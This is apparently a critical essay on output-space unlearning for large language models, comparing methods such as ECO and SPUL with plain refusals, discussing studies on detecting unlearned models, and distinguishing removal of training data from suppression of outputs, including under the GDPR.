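If the detector were perfect and the software answered every flagged query with "I can't help with that," nobody could get the forgotten material. But this wouldn't be unlearning by Liu and colleagues' definition, because a retained model would hardly ever refuse.

Some of ECO's own replies seem to fall short of the same standard. When Liu and colleagues asked what made an invented author's take on African American narratives unique, the model running on corrupted embeddings returned nothing, which they print as "EMPTY". A retained model would have made something up. Of the seven sample replies in the paper, only "Rohan Miller" looks like a retained model's guess.

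Because their definition concerns averages, Liu and colleagues could fairly dismiss a few odd replies. But on the smallest forget set, the noise variant's answers had almost no overlap in wording with the reference answers even on average, and a fixed refusal would also score close to zero. If low overlap disqualifies the refusal, it counts heavily against the noise variant too.

An idealised version of SPUL would use a soft prompt that always makes the model answer "unknown" to queries about the forget set. This may feel closer to forgetting than a message added by other software, because the model produces the word itself. Under a definition based on outputs, however, the two are equivalent, since the user sees "unknown" either way. Anyone who thinks the soft prompt better deserves to be called unlearning must be relying on what happens inside the model. For customer reviews, "unknown"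 is an especially poor match for a retained model's output, since a retained model would still label most of them correctly.

For facts about a person, the strength of the objection to fixed replies depends on how the retained model would behave. TOFU's retained models guess, because they learned from thousands of questions that all had confident answers. Developers train some chat models to admit when they don't recognise a name, and a retained version of one might well reply that it doesn't know who the novelist is. There would be no reason for it to reply that it can't discuss her, because that implies there is something to discuss. The objection is therefore strong against a refusal but weaker against a plain admission of ignorance.

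### Why corrupt a query instead of refusing it

Once an owner has a good detector, refusing the prompts it flags is simpler than corrupting their embeddings, because there is no noise to tune and the large model doesn't have to run at all. Whether corruption is worth the extra work depends on what the owner wants.

Making a model answer as if it had never seen certain data matters most to someone who wants to know what the model would have been like without that data. Only training a model without the data would show this. A refusal gives no information about it, and ECO gives little, because its corruption strength is tuned towards a score that the experimenter supplies in advance. If the experimenter assumes that a retained model would get 25% of the questions right, ECO will produce a model that gets about 25% right, even if the assumption is wrong.

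Imitation also matters when the owner wants to hide that anything has been forgotten. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone in a small town except one man, the refusal draws attention to him. A believable wrong answer would not, although an empty reply might. Liu and colleagues don't test ECO for this purpose, even though it is where corruption has the clearest advantage over refusal. They explain in an appendix that they don't consider the privacy aspect of unlearning, and that in their threat model, learning whether a particular example was in the training data doesn't significantly increase the risk.

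For hazardous knowledge, a refusal works as well as corrupting the prompt, since neither gives useful help to someone asking about a weapon. Refusals are also safer when the detector wrongly flags a question. A student whose harmless virology question is refused can see what happened and look elsewhere, but if the prompt is corrupted, she might get a fluent wrong answer and believe it. Refusing would also be enough to stop a model from reciting a novel.

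*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related problem with what it calls untargeted unlearning, which suppresses the original answer without specifying a replacement. The behaviour these methods try to imitate is unpredictable and may include hallucinations (confident false statements). An invented answer about a real person could do more harm than the true one it replaced. Liu and colleagues accept either a wrong answer or a refusal when the question is about a private individual, but a refusal seems clearly better unless the goal is secrecy.

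One of their side experiments also weakens the claim that corruption succeeds by imitating a retained model. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 100 replies that either admitted ignorance or refused to answer, then tuned the corruption strength to bring the unlearned model's output closer to those replies. The same replies were the target for every task and were unrelated to a retained model.

| Target for tuning | Forget quality on TOFU | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Similarity gap on BBC News |
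|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for each task | 0.9674 | 26.6% | 11.8 |
| "I don't know" or a refusal | 0.9188 | 25.8% | 11.8 |

The scores hardly changed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that owners don't need to choose a target for each task, but the evidence for this is weak. The BBC News figures are identical because the procedure was the same in both cases. The two TOFU scores must come from forget sets of different sizes, since the test can give 0.9188 with 40 questions but not with 400, and 0.9674 with 400 but not with 40. The only remaining comparison is chemistry, where any strong corruption gives a score near 25%.

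The result still makes sense, because the corruption strength is a single number. Adjusting it can make a query more or less unreadable, but can't train the model to write a refusal or a plausible guess. If such different targets lead to the same scores, the scores are poor evidence that the model is imitating any one of them.

### Whether users can tell that a model has unlearned

If the goal is to hide the removal, the obvious test is whether an outsider can detect it. Chen and colleagues tested this on RMU and NPO, two methods that change a model's weights. They applied each method to four models to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge, then collected answers from the original and unlearned versions. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. They then tested it on answers to 355 new questions from each set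 and 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations not used in training.

The table gives the share of answers that the classifier identified correctly from the text alone. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
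| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

NPO was easy to detect even on unrelated questions because it had made the models' answers worse in general. Yi-34B's MMLU score, for example, fell from 72.4% to 41.5%. RMU left much fainter traces, and on Zephyr-7B the classifier did little better than guessing unless the question concerned hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Yi-34B does stand out, but on unrelated questions unlearning was no easier to detect in Qwen2.5-14B than in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and four models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend.

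The traces didn't depend only on particular words. When another model paraphrased Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the hazardous questions, the classifier's accuracy for RMU fell only from 93.2% to 92.9%. A second classifier, which used the model's internal vectors from just before the logits, identified RMU at least 98.3% of the time on every model and type of question. But users of a commercial model wouldn't normally have those vectors, and an attacker would also need labelled examples from original and unlearned models. Classifiers that used the internal vectors often transferred well between models, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B scored only 49% to 58% on the other three.

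Chen and colleagues compare each unlearned model with the original, not with a retained model. A retained model would lack the hazardous knowledge, so its answers to hazardous questions should also differ from the original's. Being able to distinguish an unlearned model from the original on those questions therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed. The results on unrelated questions are more informative, because a retained model should answer those much as the original does.

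The experiments don't cover any method that leaves the weights frozen, but ECO's design suggests that a classifier couldn't detect unlearning in responses to queries the detector lets through. The original model processes those queries with their original embeddings, so its output distribution is unchanged. This is an advantage over RMU and NPO. SPUL can't guarantee this, because its trained vectors precede every query and may leave a faint trace even in answers that are still correct.

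ECO would probably be easy to detect on flagged queries. RMU also produces garbled text in response to hazardous questions, and the classifier detected RMU from those responses on all four models. ECO would therefore hide the removal from people who never ask about the forgotten subject, but not from someone who tries a list of likely subjects and looks for strange replies.

### Removing information and suppressing output

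The remaining dispute is about what "unlearning" means. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that researchers now call unlearning. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on a model's weights, and the surest way to do this is to retrain the model without that data. Suppression keeps particular content out of a model's outputs, which ECO and SPUL do without removing the information from the weights.

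There is a reasonable case for calling both of them unlearning. Bogen and colleagues themselves report that the term has widened since generative models became common, and Baumhauer and colleagues had already proposed an output-based definition for classifiers in 2020. Removal also doesn't guarantee what many people want from unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him, because models generalise beyond their training data. A film studio that wants no Spiderman in the output would need suppression even after perfect removal.

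The case against the wider use of "unlearning" is that it can mislead people. Someone who hears that a model has unlearned her data will naturally assume that the data no longer affects it, but ECO leaves the data's effect on the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues consider removal and suppression fundamentally different, both in the methods they require and in how the law may treat the results. They also warn that suppression is necessarily imperfect.

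Output-space unlearning uses suppression to meet a standard that comes from removal, and the goals of suppression and removal can conflict. Suppose an owner wants a model to forget a paper on designing new viruses, but the model could work out much of the paper's content from textbooks in the retain set. A retained model would then still answer many questions about the paper, and a method that matched it would have to allow those answers. An owner worried about weapons would want them blocked. WMDP avoids the conflict by setting the target at chance accuracy, but then there is no retained model to match. ECO's WMDP scores are good evidence of suppression on multiple-choice questions, but they don't show how a model that had never learned the material would behave.

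The distinction could matter a great deal for deletion requests. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets out the right to deletion and its exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering trained models as well as stored files, but Bogen and colleagues say this reading is still very much open to debate. They add that a deletion request may have nothing to do with what a model outputs.

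If the right covers only stored files, a company has to delete those files whether or not it uses ECO. If it also covers what a model has learned from them, a method that leaves every weight unchanged would be hard to present as erasure. Liu and colleagues cite the regulation as one reason for unlearning, but matching a retained model's outputs doesn't clearly satisfy it under either reading.
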